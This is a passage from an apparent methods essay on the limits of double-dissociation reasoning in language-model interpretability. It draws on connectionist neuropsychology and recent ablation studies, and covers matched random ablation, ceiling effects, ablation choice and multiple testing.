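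The double dissociation arose from how the network represented meaning. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, so they came to rely more on the clean-up units. Abstract words depended more on the direct route from spelling, but both kinds of words used both routes. *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) concludes that a double dissociation can arise without separate modules.

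In Davies's more general version of the argument, two tasks both use modules M1 and M2, but the first depends more on M1 and the second more on M2. Partial damage to M1 then harms the first task and spares the second, while partial damage to M2 does the reverse. The columns of the effect matrix cross as well as the rows, so the column comparison that rules out a single shared resource does not rule out this arrangement. The arrangement is plausible for a transformer, where two behaviours might use the same heads and MLP blocks to different degrees.

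In a language model, researchers can increase the damage until nothing is left of the ablated part, which is rarely possible with patients. Complete removal of M1 should break both tasks if both need it, but leave the second intact if only the first uses it. This test depends on having identified the whole circuit, however, and the search may have found only part of a system that both behaviours share.

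Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the dispute over Plaut's network is largely about the word "module". The two damaged locations contribute to different degrees to reading the two kinds of words, so opposite deficits should be expected whether or not the locations are called modules. He suggests that researchers avoid the word and describe what their models do. This reply weakens the objection, but it also weakens the conclusion that a double dissociation supports. On his account, a double dissociation shows that the network has parts that matter more to one behaviour than to the other, but every part may still contribute to both.

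Bullinaria also argues that some early demonstrations worked only because the networks were very small. In a small network, one unit can supply so much of an output that it acts as a module, and removing it can produce a dissociation in either direction. He suggests checking whether each contribution to an output is small compared with the total. In his simulations, many contributions exceeded the total in a network with 30 hidden units, but very few did with 100. As networks became larger and spread their processing more widely, apparent double dissociations turned into single ones, in which the harder items were always lost first.

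A modern language model is far larger than these networks, but it can still concentrate a behaviour in a few parts. For example, three of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads are the main name movers in indirect object identification. Bullinaria's check depends on how concentrated the behaviour is, so a high parameter count alone does not show whether a model passes it.

A widely distributed network can produce crossed deficits if the two sets of test items differ in regularity and training frequency. A network learns an item faster if the item follows a general rule or appears often in training, and items learned faster usually survive more damage. Bullinaria trained networks on common exceptions and rare rule-following items, so that the two advantages worked against each other. Which kind of item survived longer depended on how common the exceptions were and on how he damaged the network.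 He reports that damage throughout such a network can produce even a strong double dissociation. Researchers who compare a language model's memorised facts with a rule-governed skill such as arithmetic risk the same confusion, unless they match the two classes for how often similar items appeared in the training data.

Chance can also produce crossed patterns. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, which they attribute to the tails of a bell curve. If an experimenter damages a network at random many times, a few lesions will harm one kind of item much more than the other, and a few will do the opposite. Plaut likewise found that random damage to a single pathway could produce either deficit. Neuropsychologists tend to report their most striking cases, and a researcher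 who tries hundreds of ablations and reports the best pair is selecting in the same way. The researcher therefore has to test the chosen pair on new prompts.

### One process with opposite effects

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, went further and argued that a single process can mimic both single and double dissociations. The column comparison assumes that losing more of a shared resource never improves performance. This assumption is reasonable for memory or attention but less safe for behaviours that compete.

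Suppose a language model has one setting for how much weight it gives to the user's opinion. Raising it makes the model agree with the user more often and makes it less likely to state a fact that the user has denied. Ablating parts that raise the setting would reduce agreement without harming factual accuracy, and might improve accuracy. Ablating parts that lower the setting would do the reverse. The effect matrix would then show a perfect crossed pattern even though both classes depend on the same setting. Negative cross-effects, where each ablation improves the other class, would be a warning sign, but they would not be visible if the other class were already at its ceiling.

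Dunn and Kirsner therefore proposed a stricter criterion, reversed association. It requires at least three conditions, so that the two scores move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. These invented accuracies meet it:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80 | 80 |
| First ablation | 50 | 90 |
| Second ablation | 60 | 60 |

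The first ablation lowers A and raises B, while the second lowers both. A single setting could not produce this pattern if each score always rose or always fell as the setting increased, because the two scores would then always move together or always move in opposite directions. In a commentary on the debate, Kadlec and van Rooij endorse this criterion as sufficient to infer at least two processes.

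Reversed association can correctly show that there are at least two processes without showing that A and B have separate circuits. In a language model, the second process could be general competence with language, which almost any destructive ablation reduces. For example, the three rows above could come from one setting that trades A against B, plus an ablation that makes the model worse at everything.

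### Crossed deficits in a computer chip

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) makes a related point with a machine whose design is fully known, the MOS 6502 chip from the 1970s. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, disabled its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher could pair a "Donkey Kong transistor" with a "Space Invaders transistor" and report a double dissociation.

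The chip has no module for Donkey Kong. The same processor runs every game, and its transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. The lesions do show a difference between the games, since one needed an operation that the others could do without, but they don't show that the transistor is specific to that game.

The analogy is imperfect because a programmer writes a game separately from the chip, whereas training shapes all of a language model's weights together and could in principle produce a circuit specialised for one behaviour. A circuit in a language model also usually has many parts, unlike a single transistor. But the example still shows that ablating a general operation will look the same as ablating a circuit dedicated to one behaviour class if that class is the only one tested that needs the operation. The obvious way to tell the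 two apart is to add classes that might also need it.

### Modularity as the best explanation

Defenders of double dissociation mostly accept that other explanations are possible. Teuber wrote in 1955 that the pattern was "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a brain area has a specific function. But the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically, and he later called the inference a pragmatic argument that was just as valuable. Shallice complained that explanations in terms of separate subsystems had come to be "treated illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference".

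He gave a counterexample. One patient might be blind in one part of the visual field and another patient blind in a different part. This is a double dissociation, but it makes little sense to say that the two parts belong to different modules, because they are regions of one continuous map.

Davies defends the method as inference to the best explanation. On this view, a double dissociation has to make separate modules more plausible than the rival explanations, given everything else researchers know, but it doesn't have to rule the rivals out. Patient data can be strong evidence without being proof. For example, one patient with brain damage read "guilty" aloud as "hangman", a word related in meaning that shares no sounds with it. According to the leading theory at the time, readers must convert print to sound before they can reach a word's meaning. The error counted heavily against that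 theory, although a determined defender could have found a way to save it.

Connectionist models added rival explanations of double dissociations, and Davies thinks this made the method's real logic easier to see. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995), in *Can neuropsychological evidence inform connectionist modelling?*, addressed the worry that damage reveals little about systems without rigid modules. They presented two models of spelling that explain patients' errors despite blurred boundaries between modules. Patterns of damage can therefore help researchers choose between detailed models even when none has sharply separate parts.

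Chater is more sceptical. He concludes that double dissociation can't reliably uncover cognitive structure "as an abstract principle", and that researchers must judge each case separately, using other evidence as well. Davies would agree that there is no general rule for inferring modules from a double dissociation. They differ mainly in how strong they expect this evidence to be in a typical case.

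How convincingly a double dissociation shows separate modules in a language model depends partly on what the researcher believed before seeing the effect matrix. Cognitive neuropsychologists assume that the mind consists of somewhat independent components and use dissociations to identify them. A researcher asking whether a language model is modular can't assume the answer, and the design of a transformer doesn't make modularity especially likely. Researchers should therefore be less convinced at first by a crossed pattern in a model than by the same pattern in a patient. In a model, though, they can test rival explanations directly by freezing backup components, removing a circuit completely or repeating the comparison with new prompts and more classes.

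### Whether a necessary part does the computation

Premise 4 also makes a claim about what the separate parts do. Even if two behaviours do depend on separate parts, an ablation shows only how the rest of the model performs without them. A car won't start without its battery, even though the battery doesn't turn the wheels. Roll and colleagues take the cautious view for this reason. Removing a part can also put the model into a state that never occurred in training, so they treat the resulting failures as a stress test of the model rather than a description of what the part normally does.

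Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how far researchers can go beyond necessity. He studied attention heads in three open models with seven to eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The prompts covered five kinds of simple computation, namely arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. He put the heads through four tests:

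- **Necessity:** does ablating the heads harm one kind of prompt more than the others?
- **Decodability:** can a simple classifier tell from the heads' outputs which computation the prompt requires?
- **Reversal:** after an ablation, does restoring the heads' original outputs in the same prompt repair the damage?
- **Transfer:** does copying a head's output into a different prompt make the model perform the first prompt's computation there?

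Researchers often treat the first three as enough to say what a head does. Transfer is more demanding because the supposed content must have the same effect in a new context.

Clock-time arithmetic in Qwen looked like a promising case. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on clock-time prompts, which divides the probability by about 6.5 on average, and by at most 0.486 on any other kind, a factor of 1.6. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired only 6 per cent, so the model needed the head while it was processing the question.

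Quirke then took this head's output on a prompt that asked for the sum of two times and copied it into a matching prompt that asked for a subtraction. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. This is not evidence that the head transferred addition, because the log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same computation. The head was carrying information about the source prompt in general, and the model did not switch operations. The head is also in the first layer, where it can read only the tokens and their positions, so it can't be doing the arithmetic on its own.

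Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests with the repair at the prompt. None passed the transfer test. The effect was close to zero or in the wrong direction in five cases, and no more specific than a control's in the other three.

An experimenter could easily have mislabelled another head in Qwen even earlier, calling it an arithmetic head because it dominated the arithmetic results. Restoring its output in the prompt repaired only 2 per cent of the damage, so it acted while the model was producing the answer. When Quirke had the model write out answers to a wider range of prompts, ablating the head did not harm only arithmetic. He makes the much more modest claim that the head supports the answer.

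Quirke ran two positive controls to check that the method could detect a transfer, because the transfer failures would otherwise mean little. In Qwen, he used a function vector, a direction in the residual stream that represents a task, which he derived by averaging over worked examples. Adding it to a prompt that did not specify the task raised success from 27 to 80 per cent, but it had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. In a tiny transformer trained on addition and subtraction, he could override an explicit instruction, but only in the one training run out of three that had formed a compact representation of the operation. These controls show that the method can work, but not that it would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a large model when the prompt specifies something else, which is the situation that matters here.

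Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and not all of the results for heads have confidence intervals. He therefore does not claim that these models lack portable operations.

Transfer may also be too strict a test of whether a head takes part in a computation. A head might supply the numbers to add, for example, while an MLP block combines them. That head would be part of the mechanism for addition without carrying an instruction to add. The heads may therefore take part in the computation even though transfer failed. But the failures do show that selective damage, even together with decodability and repair, does not establish what the heads contribute, and a double dissociation establishes only the selective damage.

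### When one behaviour depends on another

Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, gives a clear example of selective damage that suggests the wrong function for the damaged part. Niu trained small transformers on about 40,000 artificial facts, each linking one entity to another. The models had to recall single facts and answer two-step questions, which are like asking which city someone's employer is based in when the model has learned the employer and the employer's location as separate facts. Niu tested two-step accuracy on combinations unlike those in training.

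The main model had an explicit memory made of 128 small networks called experts. A router chose which experts to use each time the model read from the memory. Niu zeroed random portions of the experts' parameters in five trained copies of the model and measured both abilities:

| Share of expert parameters deleted | Recall of single facts | Two-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 80.7% |
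| 25% | 99.7% | 52.4% |
| 50% | 79.1% | 2.0% |
| 75% | 11.6% | 0.1% |

An experimenter who tried only the 25 per cent deletion would find a single dissociation, with recall intact but more than a third of the correct two-step answers lost. By premise 4, she would conclude that the experts combine facts and that the facts are stored elsewhere. Larger deletions show that this is wrong, because recall collapses too, falling to 2 per cent when all the experts are deleted.

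The pattern arises because the model answers two-step questions by recalling one fact and using the result to recall the next. Niu found that the model used the same main expert for a fact whether it was the answer to a direct question or the second step of a two-step question. When he replaced the intermediate entity with one from another question, the answer changed to match the replacement in 92 to 99.5 per cent of cases.

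The loss is larger than two chances for error would produce. If a two-step answer needed only two successful and independent recalls, recall of 99.7 per cent would leave two-step accuracy at about 80 per cent, and recall of 79.1 per cent would leave it at about 50. The actual figures were 52.4 and 2.0. The scoring may explain the difference. A single fact counts as recalled as long as the right word ranks first, so the memory's output can deteriorate considerably before the score changes. In a two-step question, the second lookup depends on that weakened output.

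The router is a further counterexample to premise 4. It selects experts and has only about 0.15 per cent as many parameters as they do, yet zeroing it reduced recall to 1.3 per cent. A drop in recall therefore can't show whether the model has lost the facts or only access to them.

Niu used small models, artificial data and a built-in memory, so the thresholds will not carry over to ordinary language models, but the reasoning applies to any pair of behaviours where one needs the other. As with the memory patients Molaison and KF, only the opposite dissociation would count against such dependence. Here that would be a lesion that abolished recall but left two-step answers intact, and none of Niu's lesions did this.

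## Separating specific loss from generic damage

An ablation can lower accuracy on a behaviour class without removing anything specific to that class. This generic damage comes from lost capacity, activations unlike those in training, and errors that spread to later computations. Of these causes, a double dissociation rules out only lost capacity as a complete explanation.

### Why any ablation can hurt

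Ablating parts of a model reduces its capacity, so the model may do worse at everything. The column comparison shows that lost capacity alone can't explain a double dissociation, because capacity acts as a single shared resource.

Unfamiliar activations can cause selective damage. In the earlier landmark example, zeroing an attention head also removed a constant 4 that later parts of the model may depend on. If only factual recall uses those parts, zeroing the head harms recall and spares other behaviours, even though the constant carries no information about any particular fact. If another head supplies a constant that only a second behaviour needs, zeroing the two heads one at a time would produce a perfect double dissociation.

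Errors that an ablation passes downstream can also impair one ability selectively. For example, a head that marks which tokens are numbers might be used for arithmetic and little else. Disabling it would break the model's arithmetic even though other parts do the calculation.

A double dissociation also doesn't show how large the generic damage is. In the first invented effect matrix, ablating circuit A lowered the score on class A by 50 points and on class B by 4. The 4-point drop might come from entanglement, or any ablation of that size might cause it. Matched random ablation estimates the generic damage by disabling randomly chosen parts equal in number and type to those in the circuit.

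### Matched random ablation step by step

1. Split the prompts into a discovery set, used only to find the circuit, and a held-out set, used only to measure effects.
2. Count the circuit's parts by type and layer, for example three attention heads in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11.
3. Draw a random set of parts with the same counts, leaving out the circuit's own parts.
4. Disable the random set exactly as the circuit was disabled, and measure every behaviour class on the held-out prompts.
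5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with many random sets.

The random sets need to match the circuit in the number, type and layer of their parts. Type matters because one MLP block in GPT-2 Small has about 24 times as many parameters as one attention head, so random heads are a poor control for a circuit that contains MLP blocks. Layer matters because more of the model depends on early parts than on late ones. The random sets must also exclude the circuit's own parts, since including them would raise the estimate of generic damage.

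Let $R_1, \dots, R_n$ be the random sets drawn to match circuit $X$. The excess drop on class $Y$ is

$$e(X,Y) = d(X,Y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(R_i,Y).$$

A positive excess on a class outside the target is entanglement. In the invented example, if ablating random sets lowers class B's score by an average of 3 points, circuit A's excess on class B is only 1 point. The subtraction also helps when two circuits differ in size, because each is compared with its own random sets.

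The average alone doesn't show whether an excess is unusual. If $k$ of the $n$ random sets do at least as much damage as the circuit, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

Adding 1 counts the circuit as one of the draws, so $p$ can never be zero. The number of draws sets how small $p$ can get. With ten draws, it can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.001 takes at least 999.

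Held-out prompts are necessary because a circuit search favours components whose measured effects are inflated by chance. Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads had any real effect on a task. Their measured effects would still vary from one set of prompts to another, and removing the five highest scorers would appear to harm performance on the prompts used to select them. Random sets of heads don't have this bias because they aren't chosen by score. Measuring both the selected heads and the random sets on new prompts removes the bias from the comparison.

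### An audit of GPT-2 Small

Juli Huang's *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* applies most of this procedure to GPT-2 Small, using a copying task and an arithmetic task with 200 prompts each. A copying prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, so the model should continue with the fourth. An arithmetic prompt asks for the sum of two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang selected heads using half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half.

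The audit began with an error in existing code. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 heads, and each head outputs 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies it by an output matrix, so each of the 768 results depends on all 12 heads. To remove one head, an experimenter must zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication. The code zeroed 64 numbers after it, which deleted part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place.

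Huang measured each head's effect on copying with both versions of the code. The results were almost unrelated (r = 0.057), and the two versions had none of their five most important heads in common. The faulty code still changes the model's output and returns a ranking of heads, so an experimenter could easily miss the mistake. It could even produce a double dissociation, but between slices of a layer's output rather than heads. Huang guards against this with automatic checks that the code zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that removing the ablation restores the original output exactly.

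#### Floors and ceilings

The intact model answered 0 per cent of the sums and 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts correctly. Accuracy on the sums is at its floor, so every ablation appears to spare arithmetic. Copying accuracy is near its ceiling. A large enough loss would still lower it, but the right word can lose much of its probability and remain the top prediction.

Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which can change in both cases. It averaged −0.83 on copying (a probability of about 44 per cent) and −7.44 on the sums (about 1 in 1,700).

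Floors and ceilings distort an effect matrix differently. A class at its floor can create a false single dissociation, because its accuracy can't fall when the other class's circuit is ablated. It can't be part of a double dissociation, because ablating its own circuit can't lower its accuracy either. Ceilings are more dangerous because they can hide damage to both classes. For example, a model might give right answers a probability of 99 per cent on two classes, and each ablation might cut this to 10 per cent on its own class and 60 per cent on the other. Answers at 60 per cent are still the top prediction, so each ablation appears to leave the other class's accuracy intact. The column comparisons remain correct, because each class is harmed more by its own ablation, but the claim that the other class is unharmed is false.

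Using log-probability doesn't make the sums a good test of arithmetic, however, because GPT-2 Small can't do them even when intact. If an ablation makes "12" less likely after "7+5=", the model may have become worse at predicting that a number comes next. A better control would be a task that the intact model performs well but not perfectly.

#### The selected heads against random heads

The search selected three heads in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. On the held-out copying prompts, disabling one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads from the whole model and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of each kind, and none had as large an average effect as the selected heads, which gives p = 0.001 in both comparisons.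 The 144 heads ranked almost identically on the discovery and held-out prompts (rank correlation 0.974), so luck in the selection played little part.

These heads clearly matter for copying, but they also matter for arithmetic. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of correct sums by 0.273, about two-thirds of their effect on copying. Huang measured task specificity as the drop on copying minus the drop on arithmetic, and obtained a difference of 0.139. Random sets of heads had an average difference of 0.011, but the middle 90 per cent of them ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, so the result for the selected heads was within the normal range for random sets (p = 0.078).

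Huang had committed in advance to running one larger test, with 500 prompts per task, and reporting it whatever the outcome. The selected heads again beat both kinds of random heads at p = 0.001, but the gap shrank to 0.056 and its p-value rose to 0.274. A shortage of prompts probably doesn't explain this failure, since the random gaps vary largely because heads differ from one another, and extra prompts don't reduce that variation.

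In the effect matrix, the selected heads passed a column comparison with random heads but failed a row comparison between tasks. Random heads are a weak baseline because most of them have little effect on any task, so ablating parts chosen for their large effects should easily do more damage. The specificity gap in Li and Subramani makes a more demanding comparison, between a task's circuit and circuits that matter to other tasks.

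Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, trained to imitate GPT-2. The results of the faulty and correct ablations were again unrelated (r = 0.001, with none of the top five heads in common), and accuracy on the sums was again zero. Copying accuracy was 90 per cent, so the ceiling was less of a problem. Ablating the selected heads lowered the log-probability on copying by 0.586, against 0.080 for random heads and 0.054 for random heads from the same layers. This time the selected heads also passed the specificity test, with a gap between tasks of 0.492, against 0.023 for random sets. None of the 1,000 random sets matched that gap (p = 0.001).

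The same procedure thus produced different results on specificity in two closely related models, so a result in one model is a poor guide to results in another. Even in DistilGPT2, the evidence supports only a single dissociation, because Huang did not select and disable heads for a second task. That dissociation is also from predicting the text of a sum rather than from addition itself, since neither model could add.

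The audit also doesn't show what happens when five heads fail together, because Huang disabled one head at a time and averaged the effects, for both the selected heads and the random sets. The 1,000 random sets took little extra computation because they reused the 144 measurements already taken. But in GPT-2 Small, disabling the main name-copying heads and their backups together does far more damage than their separate effects would suggest. Separate effects can also overstate the joint damage. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) disabled pairs of connections in small circuits and found that in 87 per cent of the strong interactions, the pair did less damage than the sum of the two separate effects. An experimenter who disables a whole circuit at once therefore has to disable each random set at once as well.

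### How results depend on the kind of ablation

Huang used zero ablation throughout the audit and acknowledges that part of the measured effects may come from activations unlike those the model normally produces. Mean ablation and substituting activations from a partner prompt both avoid the arbitrary zero, but their results can differ from each other just as much.

Senthil Kumar studied circuits made of connections between parts of a model. The method trains a small set of added weights so that the model keeps a behaviour while using fewer and fewer connections. Each disabled connection carries an activation from a partner prompt with a different right answer. In one task, the model completes the documentation of a Python function with the right one of four argument names. The final circuits for this task in Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored between 97 and 100 per cent with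 all connections outside them disabled in this way.

Senthil Kumar then tried average activations instead. A circuit of 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and one of 512 connections in Llama-3.2-3B both scored zero, while one of 512 connections in Llama-3.2-1B scored 92 per cent. Guessing among four names would give 25 per cent, so lost information alone cannot explain the zero scores. The averages apparently pushed those two models towards wrong names.

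This is an extreme case because the test disables everything outside a circuit, which in these models means thousands of connections. The results suggest that the choice of ablation matters more as the number of disabled connections grows. A dissociation experiment disables only the circuit, so its results may depend less on that choice, but an experimenter would have to measure the effect matrix again with a second kind of ablation to check.

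Senthil Kumar also disabled the circuits themselves, with an equal number of random connections as the control. The median accuracies across eight models were:

| Behaviour | Before removal | Circuit removed | Random connections removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 99% | 52% | 98% | 50% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% | 50% |
| Copying a repeated sequence | 100% | 0% | 96% | 5% |
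| Python documentation | 100% | 0% | 97% | 25% |

Removing random connections barely affects three of the behaviours but lowers agreement by 12 points. Subtracting this from the 52-point drop caused by removing the agreement circuit leaves an excess of about 40 points. The contrast between circuit and random connections is probably sharper here than in an ordinary model, because this model was trained to concentrate each behaviour in a few connections.

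The table also shows how the partner prompt affects the size of a drop. Removing the agreement circuit takes accuracy well below guessing because the partner prompt for "The key ... is" has a plural noun such as "keys", so the disabled connections carry evidence for the wrong verb. In the partner prompt for indirect object identification, a third name replaces the second mention of the subject and favours neither candidate, so accuracy stops near 50 per cent. The partner prompts may therefore explain some of the difference between the 52-point and 47-point drops. Comparing these two behaviours across a row would be fair only if both partner prompts favoured a wrong answer or both favoured no answer.

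An experimenter who zeroes one circuit's activations and replaces another's with their average can't compare the effects of the two ablations. Zeroing an indirect object circuit may remove whatever makes the model expect a name, while replacing its activations with their average over prompts that all call for a name removes only the information about which name is right.

### Random controls across four tasks and three models

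Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, used mean ablation and disabled whole groups of heads together. The study covered three open models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B, and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Xu gave them four tasks:

- indirect object identification;
- greater-than, which requires a later year to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17";
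- successor sequences, such as continuing a list of weekdays;
- variable binding, which requires remembering which of two people lives in which city.

Xu chose heads by where they attend, not by how much damage their removal causes. For example, the greater-than heads attend from the end of the prompt to the starting year. As a control, Xu disabled the same number of other heads, picked at random from the same layers. Xu reports results with ten random sets for three of the tasks. Each cell below gives the drop in accuracy from disabling five selected heads, followed by the mean and standard deviation of the drop for the random sets, all in percentage points. A negative number means accuracy rose.

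| Selected heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: attend to the right name | −7; −2.7 ± 4.0 | 17; 9.6 ± 8.8 | 18; 0.5 ± 5.1 |
| Indirect object: attend to the wrong name | 33; 4.4 ± 7.3 | 32; 6.6 ± 9.3 | −1; 10.6 ± 13.5 |
| Greater-than | 69; 0.0 ± 0.0 | 1; 0.0 ± 0.0 | 5; 0.0 ± 0.1 |
| Successor | 38; 21.0 ± 29.5 | 81; 57.5 ± 18.1 | 2; 21.3 ± 31.7 |

A single random set of heads can be a misleading control. In OLMo, disabling the heads that attend to the wrong name lowered accuracy by 32 points, while disabling the first random set raised it by 5. Xu initially described the ratio between the two effects as infinite. Disabling each of ten random sets lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, which brought the ratio down to 4.8.

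Ratios are unstable when the random effect is close to zero. The largest finite ratio in the study is 34, from a drop of 18 points against a random mean of 0.5. But the random sets had a standard deviation of 5.1, so ten different sets could easily have produced a mean of 2 and a ratio of 9. The difference of about 17 points is a more reliable summary. Ten sets also can't establish significance at the usual 0.05 level, because the smallest p-value they allow is 0.09.

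#### Heads in the first layer

The successor results show a limit of layer matching. All five selected heads in OLMo are in layer 0, the first layer, where heads process the raw input for the rest of the model. Disabling five random heads from that layer cost 57.5 points on average. Xu concludes that removing any five heads there is destructive, so a random set from the same layer is a weak control. In Pythia, only some of the random sets did serious damage. Their effects ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, so at least one random set harmed the task far more than the selected heads did.

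The OLMo comparison is even less informative because of a floor effect. The intact model scored 80.5 per cent on successor sequences, and disabling the selected heads lowered the score to zero. Disabling random sets of heads lowered it by 57.5 points, so the ratio of the two drops could not have exceeded the 1.4 that Xu obtained.

Xu discounts these results rather than adjusting the numbers, and relies instead on heads spread across several layers. In OLMoE, disabling heads that attend to the previous token lowered successor accuracy by 57.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for disabling the selected successor heads. Drawing the random heads from later layers would not solve the problem, because almost any group from layer 0 would then look special. Testing other behaviour classes after the same ablation would be more useful. If layer 0 heads support everything, those classes should fail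 too, and a row of the effect matrix would show this.

Three of the five heads in Huang's audit are also in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, but disabling random heads from the same layers did little damage in that audit. One likely reason is that Huang disabled heads one at a time, so the rest of layer 0 kept working.

#### Effects that accuracy misses or reverses

All three models scored 99.6 per cent on greater-than, close to the ceiling. Disabling the selected heads in OLMo lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, but it lowered the logit margin between right and wrong years by 1.98, from about 5. Similarly, on indirect object identification, disabling the heads in OLMoE that attend to the wrong name left accuracy almost unchanged but reduced the right name's margin over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. OLMoE's accuracy on this task was only 58.6 per cent, well below the ceiling, because its top-ranked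 word was often not a name, but it preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6 per cent of prompts.

Disabling five heads that Xu had selected for variable binding in Pythia raised the model's score on that task from 49 to 86.4 per cent, while disabling random heads from the same layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Disabling any one of the five alone also raised the score. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu suggests that their output was competing with the computation the task needs. In OLMo, three of the five heads selected for the same task helped the model, one hindered it, and one had almost no effect. A small drop from disabling a group can therefore hide larger effects that cancel out, which an experimenter can detect by also disabling the heads one at a time.

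Xu's results come close to a double dissociation in Pythia. Disabling the heads that attend to the previous token lowered the score on indirect object identification by 82 points and left greater-than unchanged, and disabling the greater-than heads lowered greater-than by 69 points. The effect of the greater-than heads on indirect object identification is missing. Greater-than was also at its ceiling, so its margin may have shrunk without changing the score. The pattern doesn't hold in the other two models, where disabling the previous-token heads improved indirect object identification. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group of heads with an effect of similar size.

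### Repeated testing

An experimenter who tests enough pairs of circuits will eventually find a double dissociation by chance. The number of pairs grows quickly, since $m$ circuits give $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, or 300 for 25 circuits.

That is the number of tests in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, by Xiao Jia, where one passed. Jia did not disable parts of a running model, but the statistical problem is the same. If each test has a probability $\alpha$ of passing by luck and there is nothing real to find, the expected number of false passes in 300 tests is $300\alpha$. If the tests are also independent, the probability of at least one is

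$$1 - (1-\alpha)^{300}.$$

For illustration, a threshold of 0.05 gives 15 expected false passes and near certainty of at least one. A threshold of 0.01 gives 3 and a 95 per cent chance, and 0.001 gives 0.3 and a 26 per cent chance. A single pass is far fewer than the 15 expected at 0.05, so either the rule for passing was stricter or the tests were strongly related. Related tests, such as those that share a mechanism, don't change the expected number of false passes, but they tend to make false passes occur together.

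A double dissociation is harder to obtain by luck than a single one because both halves have to pass. If each half had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, both would pass in 0.25 per cent of tests. Among 300 pairs, that gives 0.75 expected false passes and a 53 per cent chance of at least one, which is close to what Jia found. But if circuit A really does affect its own class selectively, only the other half has to pass by luck, and the chance of a false pass is 5 per cent.

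Jia did not accept the one pass as evidence of a specific mechanism, because the study also required a mechanism to pass several other tests, including a comparison of the full features with the best of several deliberately meaningless controls. No mechanism passed them all. Removing a mechanism lowered the prediction score in 2,710 of 4,320 comparisons (63 per cent), and a researcher who counted every drop as a specific loss would have reported all of them. Jia also planted a known mechanism in artificial data and confirmed that it passed every test, so the procedure can give a positive result.

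The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 300 tests at an overall level of 0.05, each would need a p-value of at most 0.00017. Matched random ablation can't produce a value that small with fewer than 5,999 random sets, so Huang's 1,000 would not be enough. An effect matrix for 46 tasks has 1,035 pairs and would need 20,699 random sets for each circuit. It usually takes less compute to test a few pairs named in advance, or to use one set of prompts to find promising pairs and a fresh set to test only those.

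Fresh prompts give a fair test only if nobody uses them while choosing the circuit. Senthil Kumar divided each task's prompts into 2,000 for finding the circuit, 2,000 for deciding whether to accept each change, and 1,000 for a final test. A typical run used the second set 32 times, so some changes may have passed by chance. On the final test, 91 of the 96 circuits still met the accuracy requirement, and the other five typically missed it by less than one percentage point. Repeated checking did little harm with 2,000 prompts, but it would be riskier with the 100 or 200 that many ablation experiments use.

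## Which retrieval accuracies to check

An effect matrix can pass every row and column comparison and still lead a researcher to name a circuit wrongly. In this invented case, she wants to know whether a language model corrects factual mistakes and grammatical mistakes with separate circuits. A class A item is "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and the model has to supply the right city. A class B item is "The keys is on the table", and the model has to supply the right verb. She finds a circuit for each class and ablates them one at a time. She also asks the model for the class A facts directly, with no mistake to correct. The accuracies, in per cent, are those of the first invented example, with a column for recall and a row for random ablation added:

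| | Class A | Class B | Recall of the class A facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 90 | 80 | 85 |
| Circuit A ablated | 40 | 76 | 42 |
| Circuit B ablated | 87 | 35 | 84 |
| Random parts ablated | 88 | 77 | 83 |

Given the recall column, "circuit A" may be a recall circuit. Class A requires stored facts and class B doesn't, so losing the facts would reduce performance on A but not B, even if the model could still correct mistakes as well as before. Without the recall column, the results would look like a clean double dissociation between two ways of correcting mistakes.

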